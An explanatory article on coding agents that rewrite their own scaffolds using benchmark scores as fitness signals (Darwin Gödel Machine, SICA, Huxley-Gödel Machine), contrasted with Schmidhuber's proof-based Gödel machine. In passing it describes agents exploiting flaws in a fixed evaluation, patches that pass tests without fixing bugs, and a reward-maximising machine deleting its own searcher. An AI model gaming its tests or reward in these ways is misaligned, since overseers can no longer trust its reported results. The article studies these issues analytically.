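# Benchmark scores as the fitness signal for self-rewriting coding agents

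## How does a benchmark score steer an agent that rewrites its own code?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads a project's files, runs commands, edits code and checks the results. Since 2025, several research groups have had such agents rewrite their own source code. The agent writes a changed version of itself, a test program runs that version on a fixed set of programming tasks (a benchmark), and the share of tasks it solves affects how much later versions will build on it. A number used to choose which versions to keep or extend is called a fitness signal. These systems descend from the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. The newer systems rely on benchmark scores instead of proof.

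### What changes and what stays fixed

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent as a foundation model coupled with a scaffold. The model is a large neural network trained by a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is everything around the model: the prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The model only produces text, so the scaffold sends it a prompt, extracts the command or edit from the reply, carries it out and returns the result. The scaffold repeats this until the work is done or time runs out.

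These agents rewrite the scaffold, which is the code around the model, and leave the model frozen, meaning that its weights don't change. Retraining a model costs far more than editing some Python files. Changes to the scaffold alone can make a large difference to the score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% of the same set with a better one.

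*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu et al., 2026) calls a coding agent "self-evolving" only if it changes a reusable part of itself and then uses the changed part in later work. Fixing a bug in a web framework doesn't count, because it improves the framework but leaves the agent unchanged. Such a change to the agent is called a self-modification, and the resulting version is the child of the version that made it.

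Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that an agent's score on fixing other people's bugs should also reflect its skill at modifying itself, because self-modification is a coding task. The agent's scaffold is a repository of source files. To improve it, the agent takes a description of a wanted feature and edits the files until the feature works, which is also what the benchmark requires. An agent that scores higher on the benchmark should therefore be better at making the next change to itself, and the gains could compound. They describe this as a key assumption of the work.

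### The benchmarks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench, the benchmark at the centre of this research, from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept the pull requests that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

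In each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the original repair, and must produce a patch, a set of edits to the files. It never sees the tests that will grade it. Some of these tests failed before the original repair and passed after it. Others passed both before and after, and check that the patch breaks nothing else; the median task has 51 of them. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

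SWE-bench Lite has 300 of the more self-contained tasks from the original SWE-bench. Jimenez's group made it because the full set is slow and expensive to run. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. To make it, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers on each, and dropped those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Both of the self-rewriting agents described below use Verified. SWE-bench Pro, by Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), is harder. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files for the original. Deng's team published 731 of the tasks and kept 858 private so that they could check later whether agents had merely adapted to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from the private code of startups.

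Neither Verified nor Pro has the standing it once had. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores, the best of which had reached 80.9%. It had recommended Pro as the replacement, but withdrew that recommendation after an audit, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The 2025 results come from a time when solving half of Verified was respectable.

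Polyglot, the other benchmark, comes from Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding agent Aider. Its tasks are exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The agent mostly writes one file from scratch, whereas a SWE-bench task may require small edits to several files in a large project. Gauthier's public leaderboard allows a second try after showing the test results, but Zhang and colleagues gave the agent only one try and did not show it the results.

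### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, starts from a deliberately simple agent. Its two tools are a command line and an editor that can only display or overwrite a whole file. This agent is the first entry in an archive that stores every working version the search produces. The program then runs 80 cycles, each of which produces one new agent.

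At the start of the cycle, the program picks a parent from the archive by weighted random selection, using the formula given below.

Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It receives the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, and that task's hidden tests. It is told to propose one improvement that would help on any repository and to write it up as a GitHub issue. The parent then receives the issue with a copy of its own source code and implements the change. Since o1 has already chosen what to change, the parent only has to implement it. A benchmark score is decent evidence of an agent's skill at implementing changes, but little evidence of its skill at choosing them.

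A human engineer could have thought of any of the edits described here. One change on the way to the best SWE-bench agent added a function that inspects a patch before submission and rejects it if it is empty or touches only test files. After a rejection, the scaffold resets the project and tries again with a note to the model about what went wrong, up to three attempts in all. Later changes in the same lineage let the editor display a chosen range of lines and replace a single passage without overwriting the whole file. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which built the system with a university laboratory, also lists a step that generates several solutions and ranks them, and a record of earlier attempts and why they failed.

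The program then tests the child on the benchmark. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score, even if that score is lower than its parent's. Otherwise, the program discards it. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents, about 41 of 80, passed this check.

The agent cannot change the rules of the search. In the public *Darwin Gödel Machine* code repository, the agent's code is in one file and a folder of tools, while a separate file runs the random selection of versions and keeps the archive. A version can improve its chances of being selected only through its results.

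### The lottery for parents

Write α for an agent's score, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and n for the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight in the draw is

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The left-hand factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and passes through one half at a score of 50%. The 10 sets how steeply it rises. The right-hand factor shrinks as an agent accumulates working children, which pushes the search toward versions that it has not yet tried much. Agents with a perfect score drop out of the draw.

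Suppose the archive holds two agents. Agent A solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children. The sigmoid gives it 0.5, and its children reduce that to a fifth, so its weight is 0.10. Agent B solves 40% and has no children, so its weight is just its sigmoid value, 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. B becomes the parent in 73% of draws, although it is the weaker agent. If neither had children, A would be chosen 65% of the time. Once B has two working children, its weight drops to 0.09, just below A's.

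Large differences in score still have a strong effect on selection. A childless agent at 50% has about ten times the weight of a childless agent at 20%, the level at which the SWE-bench run began. But every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance of being selected. Zhang and colleagues regard this as essential, because a weak version may carry an idea that proves useful several generations later. The line of descent that led to their best SWE-bench agent includes two children, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their own parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have ended the line at the first of them. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, dispute whether high scorers are the right parents to favour at all.

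### Staged tests, cost and results

The DGM tests each child in stages because testing is expensive. Running 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 2024 Anthropic model behind the agent. At that rate, testing 80 children on all 500 tasks would cost about $233,000. Every child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to show that it can still edit code. Those that can do so attempt another 50. A child that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts 140 more, for a total of 200.

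The middle stage is based on a ready-made sample, SWE-bench Verified mini. According to *SWE-Replay* (2026), the sample has roughly the same spread of difficulty and pass rates as the full 500 tasks, but its range of projects is narrower. All of the first 60 tasks come from the web framework Django and the documentation tool Sphinx, and the last 140 add only one more project, the astronomy library Astropy.

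A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of that probably went to testing, since testing 41 agents on 60 tasks each costs over $14,000. Testing on Polyglot was far cheaper, at about $5 for 60 tasks, because the agents solved the tasks with a smaller model, OpenAI's o3-mini. They still used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite themselves. The Polyglot score therefore measured how well a scaffold worked with one model, while the same scaffold modified itself with another. This makes it harder to argue that solving benchmark tasks and self-modification are a single skill.

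Over 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the starting agent solved 14.2% of the tasks and the best evolved agent solved 30.7%. The best open-source agent whose SWE-bench results had been independently reproduced by April 2025, built by hand by skilled engineers, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same underlying model. The search reached about the same level starting from two crude tools.

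### A greedier design

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a system built at about the same time as the DGM. In SICA, the best version so far always makes the next change, rather than a version drawn at random. It looks through the archive of earlier versions and their results, chooses an improvement and writes it, whereas the DGM doesn't leave the choice of what to change to the agent.

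"Best" also has a different meaning here. For each task SICA computes

0.5 × success + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

where the cost and time terms cannot fall below zero. The system cancels any attempt that reaches 300 seconds and halves its result. This has some odd consequences. An attempt that fails after one minute and one dollar earns 0.425. An attempt that leaves behind a correct solution but runs into the time limit, having spent five dollars, earns 0.31. A search that follows this number will look for thrift as well as skill, and will sometimes prefer a quick failure to a slow success.

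The selection set, the tasks whose results steer the search, held 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from LiveCodeBench (a collection of competition-style programming problems) and two custom exercises in editing files and finding definitions in code. Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, success on the SWE-bench tasks went from 17% to 53%. The SWE-bench score rose and fell along the way, with 38% at iteration 4, 27% at iteration 8, 47% at iteration 9, 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14. Success on LiveCodeBench rose less, from 65% to 71%.

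Robeyns and colleagues report that their five-minute limit probably kept the first version of their agent from doing all that its model could, and that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing. Some of the rise from 17% therefore reflects the agent learning to work within that limit. In a separate experiment on mathematics and science questions, where the model already did well unaided, rewriting the scaffold helped little. They also found that early ideas influenced later ones, so a poor start could hurt a whole run. The DGM chooses which agent to build on by lottery to guard against this, and a variant that always built on its top scorer did worse in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

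### One number, several jobs

Zhou and colleagues warn that researchers may use the same coding tasks to construct changes, select among versions and report the final result. In the DGM, the score by itself serves four purposes, which do not all have the same requirements.

Choosing parents requires only a rough ranking. If an agent's score is slightly too high, it is slightly too likely to be picked, but the rest of the archive can still be chosen. Errors matter more when the score decides which agents get further tests, because there is a cutoff. An agent that scores just under 40% gets no more tasks, so its score remains an estimate from 60 tasks. The final agent is the one with the highest score in the archive, and no later draw can correct a mistake. SICA's published procedure instead returns the last version, whatever its score. That version solved 51% of the SWE-bench tasks, while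 the headline figure of 53% came from the version before it.

Reporting success is the most demanding use of a benchmark score, because the score itself has to be accurate, not just the ranking of agents. The 50.0% on SWE-bench comes from the same staged tests that helped select the agent, though readers will take it as a forecast of how the agent would do on similar work. On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues ran the best agent on the full benchmark after the search ended, and it scored 30.7%, compared with 38.0% on the 50 tasks that had guided the search. The starting agent, which no search had selected, scored 14.0% on the 50 tasks and 14.2% on the full benchmark.

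## What did the Gödel machine's proof guarantee that a score does not?

Suppose a coding agent navigates a project by opening one file at a time, and could give itself a code-search tool that lists every line where a given name appears. The DGM would build a version with the tool, run it on 60 benchmark tasks, or 200 if it did well, and record the percentage solved. The program described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) would install the tool only after proving that this was better than continuing without it.

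### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine has two parts that run side by side. Bas Steunebrink, who worked on building one in Schmidhuber's group, calls them the solver and the searcher in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The solver does the useful work, which in this example is repairing bugs. The searcher looks for changes to any part of the program, including itself, and can make a change only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

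The designer defines "worthwhile" with a utility function. Schmidhuber's standard choice is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is everything in the machine's memory, including its program, and Env is the state of its environment. The reward at step t is r(t), and T is the last step. E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For the coding agent, the designer might award one point for each correct repair and subtract something for computing time. The designer could also choose another goal, such as making the worst outcome as good as possible, if someone can write it as a formula.

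The searcher reasons from axioms, statements it accepts without proof. Some describe the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory. Others give the rewards and costs of actions, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the utility function and the machine's own initial code. A program can describe itself without circularity because it can contain instructions for printing itself. Axioms about the environment need not predict which bugs will turn up. They may specify only that the bugs come from one of a certain set of probability distributions, without identifying which one.

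The searcher tries small programs that write proofs. Shorter programs get more time, and every program's time doubles each round. A program can extend its proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording the current contents of part of the memory. These operations allow no invalid steps, so checking a proof is trivial and all the effort goes into finding one.

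The proof-writing program also writes a candidate called *switchprog*, the code that would carry out the change. In the example, switchprog copies the search tool into the agent's folder of tools and adds a line about it to the prompt. It could equally well replace the entire machine. The search succeeds when a proof ends with a statement of this form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

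u(state at time t₁ with the switch at 1) > u(state at time t₁ with the switch at 0)

If the switch is 1, the machine hands control to switchprog at time t₁; otherwise it carries on searching for other candidates. Time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. If the proof is complete before t₁ has passed, the machine sets the switch to 1 and runs switchprog. It only has to prove which of the two utilities is larger, without calculating either.

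### Why it can accept the first change that it proves

The machine takes the first improvement it can prove, but it must prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, so the rule isn't greedy. The right-hand side of the inequality already includes whatever the searcher would find later, because the searcher keeps running while the switch is at 0.

As an invented example, suppose the agent has time for 1,000 more tasks, solves 40% of them now, and would solve 45% with the search tool. Suppose the axioms also imply that after another 100 tasks the searcher will find a version that solves 60%. Leaving the switch at 0 then leads to 40 + 540 = 580 solved tasks. A switchprog that installs the tool but overwrites the searcher leads to only 1,000 × 45% = 450, so its target theorem is false, even though the tool improves the present agent. A switchprog that installs the tool and leaves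 the searcher running leads to 45 + 540 = 585, so its target theorem is true. A benchmark would give these two candidates the same score.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises the point. If the axioms are consistent, then for any change the machine makes after proving a target theorem, starting the new program has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The target theorem states this inequality, so the machine could not have proved it if waiting were worth more. Strictly, the axioms must be true as well as consistent, since consistent axioms can still misdescribe the world. The result is also less global than its name suggests, because it compares the change only with what this particular searcher would find in the time available, not with every program that could exist.

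The same reasoning covers later changes, because Schmidhuber defines utility to count all reward until the end of the machine's life, including the effects of every change that the new program will make. The first rewrite might install a bad searcher that would then approve a disastrous second rewrite, but in that case the first rewrite would already have low utility. With one proof, the machine doesn't need a second checker to approve changes to the first, a third to approve changes to the second, and so on without end. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the "meta-levels" into one. The proof requirement also protects the machine's goal. The machine may replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is better according to the present one, so it can't simply adopt a function that gives enormous rewards for nothing.

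### What 60 tasks show instead

Suppose that the agent solved 24 of the 60 benchmark tasks before the change and solves 27 with the search tool.

The 27 is the number of patches that passed their tests, but users want correct repairs at a reasonable price for as long as they use the agent. The target theorem is about what users want, or at least the designer's formula for it, while the score is a proxy. Patches that pass their tests usually repair the bug, so the proxy is informative, but the search can't detect when a patch does one without the other. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that the DGM and its relatives keep their evaluation criterion fixed outside the loop, which leaves them exposed to agents that exploit its flaws.

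The score of 27 also describes only the version that took the test. The new tool might make the scaffold so tangled that the agent fails in its next three attempts to edit itself. That would lower the utility of installing the tool, but it would not show in the tool's own score. Zhang and colleagues infer future improvement from the present score by assuming that an agent that is better at fixing bugs is also better at modifying itself. Wang and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, knowing how well a version's descendants will turn out would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions, but a version's own score does not provide that information.

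The same agent might solve 25 or 29 tasks on a second run because the language model's replies vary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this noise, and they set the 40% threshold for further testing after seeing how much scores varied in early runs. Checking a valid proof, by contrast, always gives the same result. But the proof doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because the target theorem compares expected rewards. A Gödel machine could correctly prove that it should install the search tool and then encounter a series of bugs on which the tool does harm.

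All 60 tasks come from two Python projects, Django and Sphinx, so the score would hardly drop if the search tool skipped every file not written in Python. A proof would have to cover every kind of task to which the environment axioms give some probability, weighted by that probability. Anyone who reads the 27 as evidence about other projects is relying on an unstated axiom about the environment, that bugs in those projects resemble the ones in Django and Sphinx.

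A Gödel machine's utility function also counts the reward lost when the machine searches for proofs instead of repairing bugs. The machine can even change how it divides its time between solver and searcher, if it can prove that the new division is better. The DGM's score leaves out the two weeks and $22,000 that the run took. SICA's formula penalizes an agent for the time and money it spends on a task, but not for what was spent on the search that produced the agent. Wang and colleagues make the omission explicit in their mathematical model of coding-agent development, where only the final agent's performance counts, each self-modification uses one unit of the budget, and proofs use none.

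Wang and colleagues also assume repeatable trials, which are a real advantage for agents that use scores. Schmidhuber's machine has a single life, and it would have to use up that life to find out by trial how much reward a way of behaving brings over a lifetime. It therefore needs a way to know this in advance. Researchers can copy a coding agent, test the copy and go back to the original. The DGM's archive keeps the parent whatever the child scores. If the search tool turns out to be a mistake, the loss is a few hundred dollars in testing, plus whatever is spent on descendants of the agent that has the tool. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) caution in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that restoring an old version doesn't bring back the resources already spent, or the discoveries that the search might have made on another path.

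### What the proof depends on

If the environment axioms describe a world in which all bugs resemble Django's, the machine will act on theorems that may not hold for other bugs. The utility function needs the same care. A designer who can't write a formula for "correct repair" might reward passing tests instead. The machine would then optimise for passing tests, and its utility function would have the same gap between passing tests and correct repair that the score has. Benchmarks use tests because nobody has such a formula, so for coding agents the proof's first advantage over the score is mostly theoretical. In Schmidhuber's extreme example of a machine following its utility function, reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, and the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

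A Gödel machine must also skip every useful change that it can't prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In practice, a proof would more often be too long to find in the time available. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement. Schmidhuber accepts limits of this kind and replies that humans face them too, since without a proof of a rewrite's usefulness they "cannot do much either". That doesn't fit well with how people write software, since engineers add search tools to coding agents without proving that the tools will help, and often they do. The DGM's gains on SWE-bench came from changes that a Gödel machine would have had to skip unless it could prove them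 useful.

A more technical objection concerns the claim that one proof covers all later changes. In the example with invented numbers, the good candidate installed the search tool and kept the searcher. To count on what the searcher does later, the machine must generally accept that whatever the searcher proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, argue that the machine cannot justify this assumption if the later version reasons from the same axioms. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. A consistent system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. It therefore has no general way to certify its own proofs or those of a successor that reasons in the same way. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

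The other side of the inequality is also a problem. The current searcher keeps running if the switch stays at 0. If its axioms were inconsistent, it could prove anything, and it might find a "proof" that led it to the best possible policy. The machine can't rule this out because it can't prove its own axioms consistent, so it can't prove that installing the search tool is strictly better than waiting.

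None of this refutes the optimality theorem, which describes what follows once the machine has proved a target theorem. But the machine may never prove the target theorem for changes that keep the searcher, which are most of the changes anyone would want. One of Schmidhuber's own examples of an easy proof seems to escape this objection. In that example, the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, so it should stop preparing and start pressing, because nothing it might discover later could make up for the delay. The objection does apply to another of his examples, doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, because that change keeps the searcher.

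Fallenstein and Soares discuss some ways around this obstacle. The machine could accept only successors that reason from weaker axioms, but a machine that starts seven levels up can then justify only seven rewrites. An axiom that grants trust in later versions makes the system inconsistent. It also leads to what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent that wants a button pressed leaves the job to its next version, which will either press the button or have an argument that a later version will. Every version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. Their more promising partial solution, for their own model of an agent, lets each system trust the next about a restricted class of statements, but they regard the general problem as open. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Both are for describing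 agents that reason about themselves, and neither is a working Gödel machine.

No such machine has improved a practical agent. In the 2013 interview, Steunebrink said he was working on an implementation. He had built a programming system in which a running program could inspect and change itself, with about 50 million opportunities a second on an ordinary desktop computer. He was still encoding the system's rules of operation in a form it could reason about, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, states that no implementation existed. It argues that finding candidate rewrites would require either very powerful axioms or a search that takes too much computation to run, and that showing all future rewrites to be beneficial is "extremely hard indeed". The system it presents uses no proofs. It adds small pieces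 of code on a trial basis and removes those that perform badly, so it keeps the best code available rather than the best possible.

Schmidhuber had already relied on measurement in the 1990s. His success-story algorithm let a learning program modify itself, then undid the changes that had not led to faster reward over the program's lifetime so far. He proposed the Gödel machine in 2003 as a theoretically more powerful alternative. The DGM therefore returned to an older practice when it replaced proof with measurement, though language models now wrote the changes. The practice has continued, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (October 2026) reviews the leading self-improving agents by their benchmark results, including 56.7% and 78.3% for two systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

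### Impossible, or only out of reach?

Zhang and colleagues argue that, without restrictive assumptions about an AI system, it is impossible in practice to prove whether a modification to it will be beneficial. One of their examples is adding tools, such as code search, to a coding agent. The effect depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and a testing tool made for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

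A programmer could prove that the search tool in the example returns every matching line, but the target theorem requires far more. It has to establish that a particular language model, on seeing one more tool in its prompt, will use it at the right moments and do better as a result across all the bugs it is likely to meet. The axioms could in principle describe the model, since running it is arithmetic on a long list of numbers, but Zhang and colleagues used the models through their providers' interfaces and so had no access to those numbers. Even with the numbers, there is no known general method for predicting how such a model will behave across a range of tasks that is quicker than running it, and a benchmark runs it on some of those tasks.

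Still, this is a judgement about present-day systems, not a theorem. Wu and colleagues write more carefully that the Gödel machine can handle uncertainty through probabilistic models, but that it is difficult in practice to obtain the model and the proof for changes to a complex learning system. Schmidhuber's design supports them, since it has axioms for probability, defines utility as an expected value, and allows proofs to use observations from memory as premises. He also notes that the machine might find it useful to run experiments. A Gödel machine could therefore test the search tool on 60 tasks and use the result, 27 solved, as a premise in a proof.

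To finish that proof, it would need premises that connect 60 tasks from two projects to future bugs, passed tests to correct repairs, and the agent's current skill to the skill of the versions it will later write. A stronger theorem prover could draw conclusions from such premises, but it could not establish that they are true. Wu and colleagues' statistical certificate covers improvement on a stated evaluation, with a controlled risk of error. It does not include a comparison with the machine's whole future or a claim of global optimality.

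## Is a higher-scoring agent better at improving itself?

A Gödel machine's proof covers the current rewrite and every later one. Zhang and colleagues instead assume for the DGM that an agent with a higher benchmark score is also better at improving itself.

### From a score to better descendants

The assumption that a higher-scoring agent is better at improving itself combines three claims: an agent that solves more benchmark tasks is better at coding in general, a better coder is better at editing its own code, and an agent that is better at editing its own code will have better descendants. Any of these could fail while the others hold. Luck can raise a score without a gain in ability. An agent can write clean, working code for a change that was a bad idea. An agent that is good at editing its own code may have a scaffold that is hard to improve further.

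The claim about editing is most plausible for the mechanical part of the work. An agent that can replace one passage in a file, instead of overwriting the whole file, will find it easier to repair Django and to edit its own source. But a SWE-bench task starts with a description of the fault, and a fixed set of tests determines whether the patch worked. When an agent redesigns itself, there is no bug report, so someone or something has to decide which weakness matters most and guess how a language model will behave with a new tool or a different prompt. The only way to check the guess is to run a benchmark.

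The DGM takes most of the design work away from the agent. As the first section described, OpenAI's o1 turns a failed task into a proposal, and the parent implements it. Sometimes a fixed rule sets the topic instead of a failed task. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reports that the SWE-bench search first considers three standing goals in turn: avoiding empty patches, coping with the model's randomness and handling overlong conversations. It adopts each goal it considers with a probability of 25%, but considers empty patches and overlong conversations only if the parent has had trouble with them. If it adopts none, it picks one of the parent's unsolved tasks at random, so an unsolved task sets the topic between 42% and 75% of the time.

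The DGM therefore needs only a narrow version of the claim, that a better repairer is better at carrying out a change that someone else has specified. SICA needs a broader version because its agent also chooses the change. The evidence for the broader version is mixed. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) had coding agents design other agents. They rarely matched human-built scaffolds, and none fully surpassed the human-built baseline on SWE-bench. The few that matched a baseline mostly ran on the strongest proprietary models, so skill at coding and skill at designing agents probably rise together from one model to the next. But the question that matters for the DGM is whether they also rise together between two scaffolds around the same model.

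The DGM's lead author has since become more cautious about assuming that a higher-scoring agent is better at improving itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this assumption "limiting" and think it is unlikely to hold outside coding. They point out that an agent that scores higher on a poetry benchmark would not necessarily be better at editing its own code.

### What each part of the DGM contributes

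Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, versions of the search with one part removed or replaced.

| Version of the search | Best score, SWE-bench | Best score, Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
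| No archive; latest working version is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The most direct test of the assumption is the search in which the starting agent makes every change, so improvements in coding can't help with later edits. Compared with the full DGM, this search ended 11 points lower on SWE-bench and produced fewer new agents that could still edit code (26 of 80, versus about 41). The evolved agents were better at modifying themselves, at least in the sense that they broke themselves less often. That alone might explain the full DGM's higher final score, since a search with about 15 more working agents has more chances to find a good one.

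This comparison is between an editor that evolves and one that stays at the 20% level, so it doesn't show that an agent scoring 45% edits better than one scoring 40%. Parent selection is random, but it gives the higher scorer better odds even in such cases.

The search without an archive also fits the assumption that higher-scoring agents are better at improving themselves. Its agents modified themselves, but their best score rose only from 20% to 23%, and the share of new agents that worked was the same as when the starting agent did the editing. The agents hardly improved at the tasks, and apparently they did not improve at editing either.

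Other results suggest that the score is not a complete guide to an agent's capacity to improve. A search that always built on the top scorer ended 10 points below the lottery, and did about as well as a search whose editor never improved. The two dips in the winning lineage also suggest this, because both low scorers were ancestors of the best agent. However, those two agents may not have been especially good editors. Always building on the top scorer can also fail because that agent was merely lucky in the tests, or because the search keeps refining one approach and never tries the others.

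Each SWE-bench figure seems to come from a single run. Even the cheaper searches, with a fixed editor or with no archive, cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only on Polyglot, where three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The ablations scored at least 10 points below that average, so the full DGM's lead is probably real. The two middle rows, 39.7% and 39.0%, are too close to rank. The dips come from one lineage in one run and may be partly noise.

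### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang and colleagues call the gap between an agent's score and its capacity to improve itself the "Metaproductivity–Performance Mismatch". At ICLR 2026 they presented an alternative to selecting by score, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which chooses parents by how well their descendants do. "Huxley" refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades, groups that share a common ancestor. In HGM, a clade is a version of the agent together with all its descendants.

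The quantity they would like to know is an agent's clade-metaproductivity, or CMP. In its simplest form it is

CMP(a) = E[ the highest U(a′) among all agents a′ in the clade of a when the search ends ]

where U(a′) is the share of benchmark tasks that agent a′ solves on average, and E is the expected value over all the ways the search might go. CMP therefore depends on the search procedure as well as on the agent. Since it describes the end of the search, nobody can calculate it halfway through. HGM estimates it from the tests run so far:

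estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in the clade of a / tests taken in the clade of a

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks (50%) and its two children solve 28 and 27, while agent B solves only 24 (40%) but its children solve 33 and 36. Counting parent and children together, A's clade has passed 85 of 180 tests (47.2%) and B's has passed 93 (51.7%). HGM therefore rates B as the better parent, while the DGM's lottery is almost twice as likely to select A as B to produce a third child. The DGM could still extend B's line through B's better child, which has the highest chance of selection among all six agents because it scored 60% and has no children yet.

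The estimate is an average over the clade, whereas CMP concerns the clade's best agent, so the two can rank agents differently. Suppose an agent C solves 24 tasks and has children that solve 12 and 42. Its clade has passed only 78 of 180 tests, or 43.3%, although it contains the best agent. HGM reduces this problem by testing agents on one task at a time and giving more tests to those that have done well. If it had stopped testing C's weak child after two passes in ten tests, C's clade would have passed 68 of 130, or 52.3%, putting it ahead of both others.

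HGM picks each parent by Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among uncertain options. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centred close to the pass rate of the agent's clade, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. The distribution is narrower for clades that have taken more tests, and HGM narrows it further as the budget runs out, so weaker clades have a better chance early in the search. Between A and B alone, B would win about 88% of draws with half the budget left, and more than 99% with a tenth left.

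HGM uses a separate rule for when to make a new agent. It makes one only if the number of agents is no more than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. HGM chooses the final agent by another rule, which takes into account how many tests each agent has had.

### How well the estimates predict later success

To test whether clades are a better guide, Wang and colleagues examined the family trees from completed searches. They defined an agent's later success as the highest score among its descendants, not counting the agent itself. They measured how closely this matched the number each method uses to choose parents. For the DGM and SICA, that number is the agent's own score. For HGM, it is the clade's pass rate, but they excluded the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing the best descendant so that the predictor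 wouldn't include part of the result it was meant to predict.

The table shows the correlations on the 60 SWE-bench tasks. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

| Method and its guide | Weighted | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| DGM, own score | 0.285 | 0.406 |
| SICA, own score | 0.444 | 0.444 |
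| HGM, pass rate of the clade | 0.778 | 0.512 |

An agent's own score only weakly predicts how well its descendants do. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line prediction accounts for between 8% and 20% of the variation for the DGM and SICA. HGM's large lead depends on the weighting. Without it, the clade's pass rate is only a little better than SICA's guide, at 0.512 against 0.444. Weighting gives most influence to the large clades near the root of the tree, which overlap heavily and often share the same best descendant, so they provide fewer independent observations than there are clades. On Polyglot, however, HGM leads by a wide margin with or without weighting (0.626 weighted, 0.873 unweighted), while neither of the others exceeds 0.383.

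Even the weak correlations may overstate how well an agent's score predicts its ability to improve itself. Children inherit nearly all their parent's code, so their scores can track their parent's without any improvement. If every child were an exact copy, the correlation would still be high. "Later success" measures how good the descendants are, not how much better they are than their ancestor. The search also makes more children from the parents it favours, which gives their clades more chances to contain a high score.

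A new agent has no descendants, so its clade contains only itself and HGM's estimate is just the agent's own score. HGM therefore has no advantage over the DGM in identifying a promising agent until that agent has children with test results.

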